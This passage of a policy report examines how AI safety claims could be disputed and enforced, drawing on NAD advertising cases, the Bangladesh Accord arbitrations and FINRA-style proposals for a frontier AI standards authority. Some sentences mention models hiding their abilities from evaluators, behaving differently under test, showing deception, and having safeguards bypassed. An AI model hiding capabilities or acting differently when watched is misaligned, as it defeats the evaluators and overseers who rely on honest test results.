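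The FTC has pursued exaggerated claims about AI. It alleged that Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, had evidence of the tool's accuracy only for academic writing (Legal 500's *NAD's AI-washing Cases Remind Advertisers To Qualify Performance Claims* (2026)). However, in December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake product reviews, because it decided that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Mondaq's *The Ad Standard* (2026) reports that one of the agency's directors objected to condemning a technology just because people might misuse it. An AI developer could reasonably conclude that the FTC would take a false safety claim more seriously than a model that is merely easy to misuse.

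Private lawsuits can put more pressure on an advertiser than either body. Apple advertised its AI features as "available now" in September 2024, though several were not. NAD objected, and Apple later added clearer notices. Consumers also brought eight class actions over the same issue, and in May 2026 they asked a judge to approve a $250 million settlement, according to Mondaq's *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have To Be True*.

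### How NAD judges claims about AI products

A dispute between two hearing aid makers is the most useful recent example for AI developers. Starkey advertised its Omega AI hearing aid as "better than the rest in noisy conditions" and claimed an advantage of up to 6.5 decibels in how well wearers could understand speech. Its competitor Sonova complained. Kelley Drye's *NAD Addresses Whether Advertisers Can Use AI To Substantiate Claims* (2026) explains that Starkey had tested the products by putting various hearing aids on a dummy head, recording their output in noisy settings and counting how many words the AI transcription tool Whisper could recognise.

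Starkey argued that software is more consistent than human listeners and can take more measurements than people would tolerate. NAD agreed that AI testing has potential benefits but found no evidence that Whisper's scores matched what people with hearing aids hear. Starkey had admitted in its own paper that the method needed more work. NAD was also concerned that the comparison was out of date, because four of the five competing brands had updated their flagship models by the time of the complaint. It issued its final decision on 8 September 2026, and Starkey agreed to modify or discontinue the claims, as Legal 500 reports.

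AI developers could easily face both problems. They often use one model to grade another's answers in safety tests, so a challenger could ask for evidence that the grader agrees with human experts. A claim that a model is safer than its rivals could also be out of date within a few months.

NAD looked at safety more directly in a case about SafelyYou, whose AI system detects falls in care homes. It opened the case itself and closed it on 3 August 2026, according to Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope*. The company claimed that its system was "proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs". NAD accepted that falls had dropped significantly in homes using the system. But staff had used the system's information to change how they cared for residents, and the studies did not separate the effect of the AI from that of the staff's decisions. NAD recommended that SafelyYou modify or discontinue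 the "proven" claim. It accepted the claim that the system detected falls with more than 99% accuracy, but wanted the company to disclose that the number came from a single study (Mondaq's *NAD Reminds AI Advertisers*).

A developer that credited its safeguards with preventing cyberattacks would face a similar difficulty. Even if attacks had fallen since it introduced the safeguards, the attackers might have moved to a different model.

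NAD is also wary of advertisers turning a test result into a promise of safety. In December 2025 it examined an AI baby monitor that Horizon Brands advertised as "ensuring" infants' safety by alerting parents when their baby moved. The monitor contained an AI chip, but in the company's internal tests it detected crying with only about 78% accuracy, according to Mondaq's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny Of AI Advertising Claims*. Kelley Drye's *NAD Examines AI Claims* (2026) explains that NAD recommended that the company prominently disclose the monitor's limitations and stop claiming that it could ensure a baby's safety. By the same reasoning, a developer might be able to advertise that its model passed a named test but not that the model is safe.

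### Whether AI developers have used it

No AI developer appears to have challenged another's safety claims at NAD by early December 2026. The annual report's list of 2025 cases contains no complaint between leading developers, and NAD itself opened each of the AI cases that Mondaq discusses. Laura Protzmann, a lawyer at NAD, told the Wall Street Journal that it had begun investigating AI claims because consumers were seeing more of them and often had little way to check them (TechSpot's *Apple, Google, Microsoft, and Samsung revise advertising over exaggerated AI claims*). According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, NAD acted on its own initiative even when a service called AI-Pro risked making customers think it was ChatGPT.

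Large rivals in other industries often complain about one another. In 2025, NAD closed 11 complaints among AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, not counting compliance reviews. It referred one of them, by AT&T against T-Mobile, to the government. These companies presumably know that every complaint invites another in return, but they still file them. Fear of retaliation, which might keep members of the Frontier Model Forum quiet, therefore does not always prevent complaints.

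Mobile networks may have more to gain, though, because their disputes are often about prices and coverage, which directly affect which network customers choose. An AI developer might doubt that a ruling on a rival's tests for biological weapons risks would win it many subscribers. It would also have to keep the complaint out of the press, because NAD can refuse to continue a case that a party has publicised. A developer that mainly wanted to warn the public might prefer to publish its own test results.

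### Which safety disputes NAD could decide

NAD could decide whether a developer has good evidence for a safety claim in its advertising. If a company said that outside experts had tested a model before release, NAD could ask for the experts' reports. A company that called its model the safest on the market would normally need head-to-head tests on measures that matter in the industry, because NAD expects these for claims of superiority over a whole category. Such a ruling would carry less antitrust risk than a joint decision by developers about when to release models.

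NAD accepts complaints about national advertising from any person or organisation, so a nonprofit like LASST could also file one. Unlike in court, it would not have to show that it had suffered harm.

Many statements about AI safety may not count as advertising. NAD's rules cover paid commercial messages that aim to sell something or to persuade people of the value of a company or product. A web page telling schools that a chatbot is safe for children would probably qualify, but a long safety policy written for regulators and researchers might not. Amodei's essay on slowing AI development would probably fall under the exclusion for political and issue advertising. What counts as an advert is open to argument, and the question also came up in the Starkey decision.

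Promises about the future are also harder for NAD to review. It could use a developer's records to check the claim that it tests every model before release, but it could do much less to check a promise to pause if a later model proved dangerous, because the developer would have no results to show yet.

NAD can also decline a complaint if it is too technical for a meaningful analysis, or if the claim is already the subject of a lawsuit. Its staff could probably judge whether a company had described a test honestly, but would find it much harder to judge whether the test would detect a model that was hiding its abilities. An appeal panel drawn mostly from companies in other industries would be no better at this.

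NAD judges whether advertising is truthful and accurate, so it could not decide whether a developer should have released a model. If a developer disclosed that its new model gave novices meaningful help with biological weapons and released it anyway, a rival might have an excellent argument that the release broke the developer's safety standard, but NAD would have no false claim to correct. NAD also could not have ordered OpenAI to compensate Hugging Face.

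NAD's usual remedy could weaken safety commitments. In May 2026, during an NAD inquiry, Kami Vision, another maker of AI fall detectors, permanently withdrew its claims of continuous monitoring and very high accuracy. BBB National Programs' *In National Advertising Division Inquiry, Kami Vision Voluntarily Discontinues Claims* (2026) reports that NAD treated the claims as though it had recommended their withdrawal. This is good for buyers, who no longer see the claims, but Kami Vision did not have to change the product.

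An AI developer could respond in the same way to a complaint about its safety tests. If it had advertised that it tested every model for dangerous capabilities and could not prove it, it could delete the claim instead of running the missing tests. Its customers would no longer be relying on a false statement, but its rivals and the public would lose a promise they could hold it to. A separate legal duty to publish safety commitments and keep them would make this response much harder.

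## Binding arbitration of factory safety promises in Bangladesh

In May 2013 a group of clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a contract with trade unions to make their suppliers' factories there safe. The brands agreed to obey arbitrators if a dispute arose. The unions could enforce the brands' promises, whereas an advertiser that loses at NAD can drop its claim. The Accord is the clearest case of companies accepting binding arbitration over a private safety agreement. The unions brought two cases under it, and both ended in settlements.

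### What the brands promised

Rana Plaza, a garment factory building in Dhaka, collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people and injuring more than 3,000. Labour groups had already been trying to negotiate a safety agreement with brands. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, which took part in the talks, Gap contributed to the text but declined to sign, and announced in October 2012 that it would keep to its own factory monitoring.

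After the collapse, campaigners pressured H&M and then its competitors. The Accord began with 43 companies and 10 labour organisations, according to WSR Network's *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2020). By July 2016 more than 200 companies had signed, and the Accord covered over 1,600 factories and 2 million workers. Most of the brands, like the American nuclear operators after Three Mile Island, accepted outside scrutiny only after a disaster.

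An independent safety inspector directed the inspections. Engineers found overstressed columns, cracked floor supports and corrosion, among other dangers, according to Levine and Ambast (2020), in *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*. Factories then had to make specific repairs by set dates. Two of the brands' duties became important in the arbitrations:

- under Article 12, a brand had to require its suppliers to make the repairs on time;
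- under Article 22, it had to agree commercial terms that made the repairs financially feasible for them.

The brands did not own the factories, so both duties concerned how a brand treated its suppliers. An inspector could see whether a factory had fitted a fire door, but someone had to read the brand's correspondence and contracts to find out whether the brand had pressed for the door or paid enough for its shirts to cover the cost.

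### A committee first, then arbitrators

Article 5 of the Accord sent every dispute first to a steering committee. Brands and unions had equal numbers of votes on it, and a representative of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labour agency, chaired it. The committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to "a final and binding arbitration process" (Bangladesh Accord, *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*, 2018). The winner could ask a court in the loser's home country to enforce the award, using the New York Convention where it applied.

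The Accord therefore combined a forum, in which the industry sat with its critics, with arbitrators as a backstop. Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)*, a commentary from the month of the signing, pointed out that the Convention seemed to cover only the arbitrators' awards, not the committee's decisions. A union that won in the committee might still have had to go to arbitration to get an award that a court would enforce.

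The clause also had serious gaps. It did not name a seat, a governing law or anyone to appoint an arbitrator if the parties could not agree. For procedure, it referred to a United Nations model law, which is a template for national legislation and does not by itself provide workable rules for running a case. The parties did "muddle through", as the commentary guessed they would.

### The two arbitrations

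The claimants were IndustriALL and UNI, global union federations based in Switzerland. They accused two fashion brands of breaching Articles 12 and 22. They asked the arbitrators to declare that the brands had broken the Accord, order them to pay the cost of repairs at hundreds of factories into an account held by a neutral party, and award workers extra pay for working in dangerous buildings. Both brands denied the allegations.

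The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA), an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague, administered the cases. The dates below come from the PCA's *Termination Order* (2018).

| Step | First brand | Second brand |
|---|---|---|
| Unions file notice of arbitration | 8 July 2016 | 11 October 2016 |
| PCA appoints the presiding arbitrator | 3 February 2017 | 3 February 2017 |
| Arbitrators accept the claims for decision | 4 September 2017 | 4 September 2017 |
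| Parties report a settlement | 15 December 2017 | 18 January 2018 |
| Arbitrators close the case | 17 July 2018 | 17 July 2018 |
| Time from notice to settlement | 17 months | 15 months |

The first case had no presiding arbitrator for almost seven months. Each side had named one arbitrator, but they could not agree on a third and eventually asked the PCA's secretary-general to choose. All the parties agreed that the same three people would hear both cases, which removed the risk of contradictory rulings on the same contract.

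The brands argued that Article 5 had "significant deficiencies" that might make it unworkable, but they voluntarily agreed to arbitrate these disputes under a proper set of United Nations rules. If they had refused, the unions might have spent a long time in court arguing over whether the clause was valid. An AI developer with a valuable release at stake might be less cooperative, so a similar contract between AI developers should settle these points in advance.

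#### Whether a deadlock counts as a decision

The brands first argued that the arbitrators should not hear the claims, because Article 5 allowed an appeal only from a steering committee decision and the committee had not made one. The committee had investigated both complaints but could not agree on either. In the second case, the three brand representatives found that the complaint had no merit and the three union representatives found that it did.

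The arbitrators rejected this argument in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017). Article 5 did not specify what form a decision had to take, and a 21-day limit suggested that its drafters had not expected a long written judgment. The committee had also investigated both complaints thoroughly and sent each brand its conclusion in writing.

This was a sensible result. If the brands had won, their three representatives could have blocked any future arbitration just by voting together.

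The committee's investigators, who came from both sides, met the brands and read their documents. They did agree that the first brand was responsible for the acts of a former subsidiary, and that the second had lacked a systematic way to manage repairs until early 2016. The members of a peer forum may therefore be able to agree on facts even when they cannot agree that one of them broke the rules.

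#### What the public could know

The unions wanted the PCA to publish the parties' names, their written arguments and any award, except for business secrets. The brands wanted to keep even the existence of the cases secret, because they feared that disclosure alone would damage their reputations. They would accept publishing a redacted award at the end.

The arbitrators recognised a "genuine public interest" in an agreement that affected so many workers. But the Accord itself published inspection reports on factories while keeping secret which brands bought from them. The arbitrators therefore let the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) publish basic information about the cases and redacted copies of their orders, but not the brands' names, according to the PCA's *The Tribunal Issues Decision on Admissibility of Claims and Confidentiality* (2017).

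Other signatories could therefore read how the arbitrators had interpreted Article 5, but shoppers could not tell which brands the unions had accused. The same compromise would work badly in an AI dispute if customers needed to know which developer's model had failed its safety tests.

#### The settlements

On 7 November 2017 the arbitrators ordered the parties to hand over certain documents within two weeks. Two days after that deadline, the unions and the first brand suspended their case to negotiate, and they settled in December. The second brand settled in January 2018, about two months before the hearing. The parties have not explained the timing, but the prospect of handing over internal documents may well have encouraged the first brand to settle.

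In January 2018 the unions announced one settlement, for $2.3 million. By July the two brands had met all their terms, including paying more than $2.3 million towards factory repairs, according to The Independent (Bangladesh)'s *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases closed* (2018). The Accord was to share the money among eligible factories. In the first case, the unions and the brand agreed to split the costs of the PCA and the arbitrators equally. Each side had deposited €75,000 per case towards these costs, which did not include its own lawyers' fees. The arbitrators had agreed to charge reduced rates.

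Because both cases settled, the arbitrators never ruled on whether the brands had broken the Accord. They also did not decide what Article 22 meant by "financially feasible", so other brands learned little about how much they had to help their suppliers. But the workers got money for repairs sooner than they would have after a full hearing.

### What arbitration added to the repairs

There is no good baseline for factory safety before 2013. The Clean Clothes Campaign says that before then, companies controlled the monitoring and did not publish the results. When the two cases closed in 2018, UNI's general secretary said the Accord had led to the repair of tens of thousands of potentially deadly hazards. By 31 August 2026, inspectors had made more than 76,000 inspections in Bangladesh and recorded almost 294,000 safety problems, according to TexTalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands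 as Pakistan safety programme expands* (2026). The average factory had completed 81% of its repairs, though hundreds of factories still had outstanding hazards.

Most of this progress probably came from the inspections and the threat of lost orders. Inspectors told each factory what to fix, and a factory that refused could lose the business of every brand that had signed. Two arbitrations cannot account for repairs at well over a thousand factories. Even if only 200 factories had shared the $2.3 million, each would have received $11,500, which might pay for fire doors but probably not for strengthening a building.

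Arbitration addressed a different weakness, that a brand might not want to carry out the threat. If a supplier was cheap and reliable, the brand had a reason to overlook a missed deadline and keep buying from it. The possibility of arbitration gave brands a reason to enforce the deadlines and help pay for repairs. This effect could be worth much more than the settlements, but it is hard to measure.

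A good test would compare repairs at the two accused brands' suppliers with repairs at other factories, before July 2016 and after the settlements. Outsiders cannot run this test, because they do not officially know which brands were accused or which factories supplied them.

The cases do not seem to have deterred many companies from joining. Levine and Ambast point out that more than 180 brands signed the next version of the Accord in its first months. They may be inclined to see the process as a success, since both worked at the PCA and Levine was secretary to the arbitrators. But the number of signatories has since grown, reaching a record 300 in September 2026 (Lawler, 2026, *300 apparel brands and retails sign the International Accord*).

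### How the clause changed

The 2018 version of the Accord filled most of the gaps in Article 5. It set The Hague as the seat, had the PCA administer cases, adopted arbitration rules and specified Dutch law. In the earlier arbitrations, the two sides had argued over whether Dutch or Bangladeshi law applied, but they settled before the arbitrators had to decide.

A new agreement, the International Accord for Health and Safety in the Textile and Garment Industry, took effect on 1 September 2021. It kept the brands' legally binding commitments and included a promise to expand to other countries, according to the International Accord's *Agreement on new, expanded Accord* (2021). The Fashion Law reports that the agreement also introduced an "optional streamlined arbitration process".

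The rules for that process drew partly on the two cases. The International Accord's *International Labour Arbitration and Conciliation Rules* (2023), which date from July 2021, explain that the earlier rules suited disputes between companies over money better than disputes over workers' safety. Ordinary commercial arbitration was also too expensive and too slow for unions. The International Accord (2023), which took effect that November, made the new rules the standard procedure.

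| | 2013 Accord | 2023 International Accord |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | Committee votes within 21 days | Staff investigate and seek a settlement, then the committee seeks agreement or decides |
| Mediation | Not mentioned in the clause | Available before arbitration |
| Arbitrators | Number not stated; three sat in practice | One, whom the parties choose jointly |
| Seat and law | Not stated | The Hague, Dutch law |
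| Time limit for an award | None | 180 days from the start, unless the PCA extends it |
| Publicity | Not stated | Parties' names and the award are public, with exceptions |

The 180-day limit is ambitious, since the earlier cases took 525 and 464 days to settle. The rules let the arbitrator ask the two sides for different deposits, which makes it cheaper for a poorer party to bring a claim. If a company does not produce documents the arbitrator has ordered, the arbitrator can assume that they would have hurt its case. The parties also agree to treat their dispute as commercial, which helps because some countries apply the New York Convention only to commercial disputes.

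The committee still has equal numbers of brand and union representatives, so it could deadlock again. If it did, the 2017 ruling would give a claimant a good argument that the dispute could go to arbitration.

According to the International Accord (2024), a national council has run factory inspections in Bangladesh since June 2020, and unions, brands and factory owners each hold a third of the seats on its board. The board decides by mutual consent, so factory owners can now block a decision. Arbitration over missed repairs relies on the inspection record, so claimants would have a weaker case if owners used this power to make inspections more lenient.

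Brands are also bound only while the agreement lasts. The 2023 agreement expires on 31 December 2026 but renews automatically for three years unless a party gives notice at least 90 days earlier. The separate agreement for Bangladesh expires on the same day, and in September the parties were still preparing for renewal talks.

In 2026, Hugo Boss and the Polish group LPP chose not to renew their membership of the Pakistan Accord, a related programme, according to FashionUnited's *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord* (2026). Arbitration could not stop them from leaving. After months of criticism from unions and campaigners, Hugo Boss decided to rejoin from January 2027 (TexTalks, *Hugo Boss to rejoin Pakistan accord in January 2027*, 2026).

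### Who would bring a claim against an AI developer

Unions, not rival brands, brought the claims in Bangladesh. They had a strong motive because workers' lives depended on the repairs, and they had standing because they had signed the contract. They could also afford lawyers and did not compete with the companies they accused. In the one case where the votes are on record, all the brand representatives on the committee sided with the accused brand. They may have voted honestly, but it would be unwise to rely on companies to bring claims against one another.

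If AI developers signed a similar contract, several groups could play the unions' part:

- **Rival developers** understand the technology and have plenty of money. But they might use a claim to delay a competitor's release, or avoid making one for fear of a complaint in return.
- **Employees** are the closest equivalent to the garment workers, and they know what happens inside the company. However, many of them own shares in it and would lose money if a release were late.
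- **Companies that suffer harm**, such as Hugging Face, have a direct interest but may not want a fight with a much larger firm. They may also have no claim until the harm has happened.
- **Nonprofits** such as LASST, which sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, have the motive but little inside information.

A nonprofit looks like the best choice, as long as the contract makes it a full party. Under the 2023 International Accord, organisations that sign only as witnesses attend the steering committee as observers. A nonprofit would also need money, and the 2021 rules partly address this by allowing a common fund to cover some or all of an arbitration's costs. Developers could pay into such a fund every year, with no power to withhold money from a claimant they disliked.

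The nonprofit would also need evidence. In Bangladesh, the safety inspector gathered the facts and the unions decided whether to bring a claim. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do the inspector's job for AI. It would be better for them not to bring claims themselves, because staff would probably be less open with an evaluator who might later sue the company. But the nonprofit would need a right to see their reports.

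Developers have little reason to sign such a contract now. The brands signed after more than 1,100 people had died and campaigners had publicly linked them to the deaths. Large customers could apply similar pressure without waiting for a disaster. A government could, for instance, buy AI models only from developers that accept arbitration of their safety promises.

### Which AI safety duties are precise enough

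Under the Accord, an independent engineer listed the repairs and set the deadlines, and the brands promised to make their suppliers carry them out. The arbitrators only had to decide whether the brands had kept that promise, which was easier than deciding whether a building was safe.

AI developers could copy this arrangement. Suppose an outside evaluator found that users could easily get past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, and gave the developer 30 days to fix the problem. The evaluator could repeat the test after 30 days, and an arbitrator would only have to decide whether the developer had met the requirement, not how dangerous the model was. In one respect this would be simpler than in Bangladesh, because the developer could fix the model itself rather than having to persuade a supplier to do it.

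Some promises would suit arbitration much better than others:

| Promise | Could an arbitrator decide whether a developer kept it? |
|---|---|
| Hire an external auditor by 31 December | Yes, if the contract defines who counts as external |
| Run a named set of tests before release | Yes, from the test records |
| Fix a listed weakness by a set date | Yes, with a repeat test |
| Pause until safeguards are "adequate" | Only if someone independent decides what is adequate |
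| Keep safeguards "comparable" to a rival's | Only with an agreed measure and evidence from both companies |
| Release only safe models | Hardly, without an agreed definition of safety |

AI systems are harder to evaluate than buildings. Engineers know from long experience how much weight a column can bear, and they can inspect it again next month. AI evaluators have no comparable standards, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. A developer could therefore dispute the evaluator's list itself, and the arbitrator would again have to decide what safety requires. The contract could reduce this problem by giving the developer a week or two to appeal the list to a second evaluator, after which the list would be final.

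Delay also matters more for AI models than for factory buildings. Factories stay in use for decades, so a ruling after 17 months could still protect the people inside. An arbitrator who ruled late against an AI developer could order compensation or better tests for the next model, but could not recall copies of a dangerous model that the developer had already published for anyone to download.

A claimant would have to stop such a release beforehand. The 2021 rules allow an arbitrator to make temporary orders to prevent imminent harm, and to set a fine for disobeying them. But if the parties could not agree on an arbitrator, appointing one under the normal procedure would probably take three weeks or more. The rules let a claimant ask a court for a temporary order in the meantime.

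## FINRA and the planned standards authority for frontier AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, nonprofit self-regulatory organisation that gets most of its money from the roughly 3,200 firms it oversees. It writes and enforces their rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. An American brokerage that loses its FINRA membership generally has to stop trading, whereas a clothing brand can leave the International Accord when its agreement runs out and keep selling clothes. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a body similar to FINRA for AI. By September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning one of their own.

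### How FINRA settles disputes

FINRA separates arbitration from discipline. Arbitrators decide private claims, such as one brokerage's claim that another owes it money, and disciplinary panels decide whether a firm has broken FINRA's rules.

#### Arbitration between firms

When a firm joins FINRA, it agrees to arbitrate disputes with other members that arise from their business, with a few exceptions, so neither side can back out once a dispute has begun. Claims above $100,000 normally go to three arbitrators. When both sides are member firms, all three have a background in the industry. An all-industry panel works well enough for an unpaid debt, but it would be harder to defend if the dispute affected the safety of people outside the industry.

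The losing firm cannot appeal within FINRA and, as in other arbitrations, has few grounds for challenging the award in court. FINRA publishes awards with the firms' names, but the arbitrators do not have to explain their decision unless all the parties ask them to, so other firms may learn who won but not how the arbitrators interpreted the rules. If the losing firm neither pays within 30 days nor challenges the award in court, FINRA can suspend the firm. The threat of suspension gives a firm that has already closed no reason to pay, and some customers have been unable to collect their awards.

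From 2020 to 2024, FINRA received roughly 2,500 to 4,000 new arbitration cases a year. Most were between brokerages and their customers or staff, and only a small share were between firms. Cases typically took somewhat more than a year, or closer to a year and a half if they went to a full hearing.

FINRA also has a faster procedure for urgent disputes within the industry. A firm can ask a court for a temporary order, and if the court grants it, the arbitrators must begin their hearing within 15 days. AI developers could copy this rule for claims that a rival is about to release a model without the tests it promised.

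#### Disciplinary cases

A disciplinary case can pass through five stages after FINRA's staff have investigated:

1. The staff file a complaint, unless the firm settles, as most do.
2. A hearing panel decides. It usually consists of a hearing officer, who is a lawyer employed by FINRA, and two people from the industry.
3. Either side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee with members from inside and outside the industry.
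4. The firm can appeal to the SEC, which examines the facts and the law for itself.
5. The firm can then ask a federal appeals court to review the SEC's decision.

FINRA brings several hundred disciplinary actions a year. A firm that contests one and uses every appeal may be in dispute for many years.

FINRA's staff can require a member to produce documents and give testimony, and a firm that refuses can lose its membership. Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the advertising industry's NAD has this power. A rival that suspects wrongdoing can therefore tip off FINRA and let the staff investigate, without having to prove the wrongdoing itself. But the rival is not a party to the case and cannot appeal if the staff drop it.

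The same division would suit AI fairly well. A claim for Hugging Face's losses from the July break-in would go to arbitration, because one company harmed another. If Anthropic doubted that Google had run its promised safety tests, investigators would take the case, and they could read Google's internal records without passing them to Anthropic.

### The power to expel a firm

FINRA's decisions are binding because federal law requires brokerages to be members. The law firm Stradley Ronon notes that the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, to join. Alpine went to court to argue that a private body should not have so much power.

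In 2022 a FINRA hearing panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and charged them unreasonable fees, including $5,000 a month to keep an account. The panel ordered Alpine's expulsion and issued a cease-and-desist order against the misconduct. Alpine's appeal within FINRA put the expulsion on hold. FINRA's staff then alleged that Alpine had violated the cease-and-desist order tens of thousands of times, and in 2023 they began a faster proceeding to expel it immediately.

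Alpine's lawsuit, *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, relied partly on the "private nondelegation doctrine", under which Congress may not give a private body government power unless a government agency supervises how the body uses it. Alpine also argued that if FINRA was part of the government, its officers had not been appointed as the Constitution requires.

In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court treated immediate expulsion differently from other penalties because it would force the firm to close its securities business, which the SEC could not later undo. But the court let FINRA continue its case against Alpine and did not decide whether FINRA's officers needed a constitutional appointment.

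The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. AltsWire, a trade publication, reports that FINRA has changed its rules so that the SEC must review an expedited expulsion before it takes effect. The remaining constitutional claims went back to the district court, which dismissed them in 2026. Alpine had not filed an appeal when AltsWire reported the ruling.

FINRA's powers remain in dispute despite the dismissal. A different appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled on another challenge in March 2026. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes that decision as a procedural win for FINRA but a substantive warning.

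Under the Alpine ruling, if Congress gave a private body the power to shut down an AI developer, a government agency would probably have to review any shutdown before it took effect. It is less clear whether a ban on one model would need the same review. A developer could survive a two-month delay, although it might lose a lot of money.

FINRA usually delays penalties until its internal appeal is over, because a firm should not suffer for a mistake that an appeal might correct. A body for AI would need the opposite rule and keep a model unreleased until the appeal is over, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. It would owe the developer a decision within weeks.

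### Hassabis's framework

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA. The industry would provide most of the funding, which would have to be substantial to attract good technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should form a majority (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

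The body would first choose a set of benchmarks. A developer whose model scored above certain thresholds on these would count as a "Frontier Lab", wherever it was based and whether or not its models were open. Less capable models would be exempt. Frontier labs would submit each new model for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Government laboratories would help with tests that involved national security.

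Developers would submit models for testing voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Such coordination would need clear legal authority because of the antitrust risk.

Hassabis does not explain how a developer could contest a failed test. He also leaves out penalties and any way for one developer to file a complaint against another. These are large gaps in the mandatory version, because a wrong test result would keep a developer out of its most valuable market.

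The benchmarks could cause disputes. Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter, so a developer might train a model for one version of the tests and face another at release. The body would need a rule on which version applied, ideally one that let it add an urgent new test without making every developer start again. The definition of a frontier lab would also cause arguments. Hassabis expects developers to want the label for its prestige, but one whose model scored just above the threshold might prefer to avoid the expense of the review.

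### The Treasury-backed plan

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly helped develop the proposal, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The report, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), did not establish how the regulator would be funded, what tests it would run or what the SEC would do.

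The SEC is used to supervising self-regulatory organisations, but its existing powers over them concern securities markets. Its staff understand brokerages and would not ordinarily be able to judge an appeal about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. An executive order could create a voluntary testing scheme, but Congress would probably have to pass a law before the new standards authority could keep a model off the market.

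The federally supervised version has apparently stalled. A draft executive order for it failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then turned to a body without government oversight. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that they had been discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei's September essay on slowing down. Later that month, The Information reported that they tentatively planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Stan relays the report without having verified it, and adds that the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying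 outside auditors.

By early December no reliable report had confirmed that the authority was operating. The companies had published no rules on membership, appeals, penalties or disputes between members. Other developers may not want to join. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

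| | FINRA | Hassabis's framework | Treasury-backed plan | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight, agency not named | SEC | None |
| Must firms take part? | Yes, to trade | Not at first, later yes for the American market | Not public | No law requires it |
| Who hears appeals? | A FINRA council, the SEC, then a court | Not stated | Not public | Not public |
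| Disputes between members | Compulsory arbitration | Not stated | Not public | Not public |

The Standards Authority would resemble FINRA in its funding and tasks, but it could not stop an expelled member from doing business, which is the power that makes FINRA's rulings binding. If it expelled OpenAI, OpenAI could still sell ChatGPT. As clothing brands did in Bangladesh, members could partly make up for this by agreeing in a contract to obey an arbitrator who found that they had skipped a test, but the contract would bind only the developers that signed it.

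Without a government supervisor, the authority would also be more exposed to antitrust claims. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange had violated the Sherman Act by ordering its members to cut their private wire connections to two Texas securities firms without giving the firms a reason or a hearing. The Court ruled this way partly because the SEC had no power to review this kind of order. Cohere, which has already called the Standards Authority's founders a "cartel", could make a similar argument if the authority withheld a certificate from it. The authority's best protection would be to give written reasons and a fair appeal.

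### Licensed verifiers, the opt-in alternative

Some proposals would have several private bodies compete to certify AI developers, instead of creating a single body like FINRA. Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, proposed this in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government would license the private bodies, and certification would be voluntary for developers. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

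Under Ball's plan, a private body could revoke the certificate of a developer that broke the body's rules, ending the protection the certificate gave. The government could revoke the licence of a private body that negligently ignored such breaches.

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, started from the same idea. Under the 2025 text, the state's attorney general would designate the private verifiers, whose certificate would give a developer a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Legislators have since amended the bill, and the details here describe only the early text.

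A verifier would withdraw its certificate from a model that no longer met its requirements. The attorney general could revoke a verifier's designation, for instance if the verifier failed to follow its own plan, lost its independence from the industry, used obsolete methods, or had certified a model that caused significant harm. The defence depended on whether the model had a certificate when the injury happened, so withdrawing the certificate later would not help the injured person.

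The early text gave a developer that lost its certificate nothing like FINRA's series of appeals. The developer could have sued the verifier for breach of contract. It might also have relied on a California rule that certain private associations must treat people fairly when their decisions have serious economic effects, though whether a court would apply that rule to an optional certificate is uncertain. A verifier that lost its designation would have been in a stronger position, because courts can ordinarily review decisions by state officials.

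Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes such verifiers, argues that a jury in an ordinary negligence case might have to judge what a developer should have foreseen ten years earlier. A certificate would let the developer show that it had met a "heightened standard of care" when it built the model, MeriTalk reports from an event where he spoke. The parties would then argue about whether the developer complied with the verifier's rules, which is a narrower and clearer question than whether it behaved reasonably.

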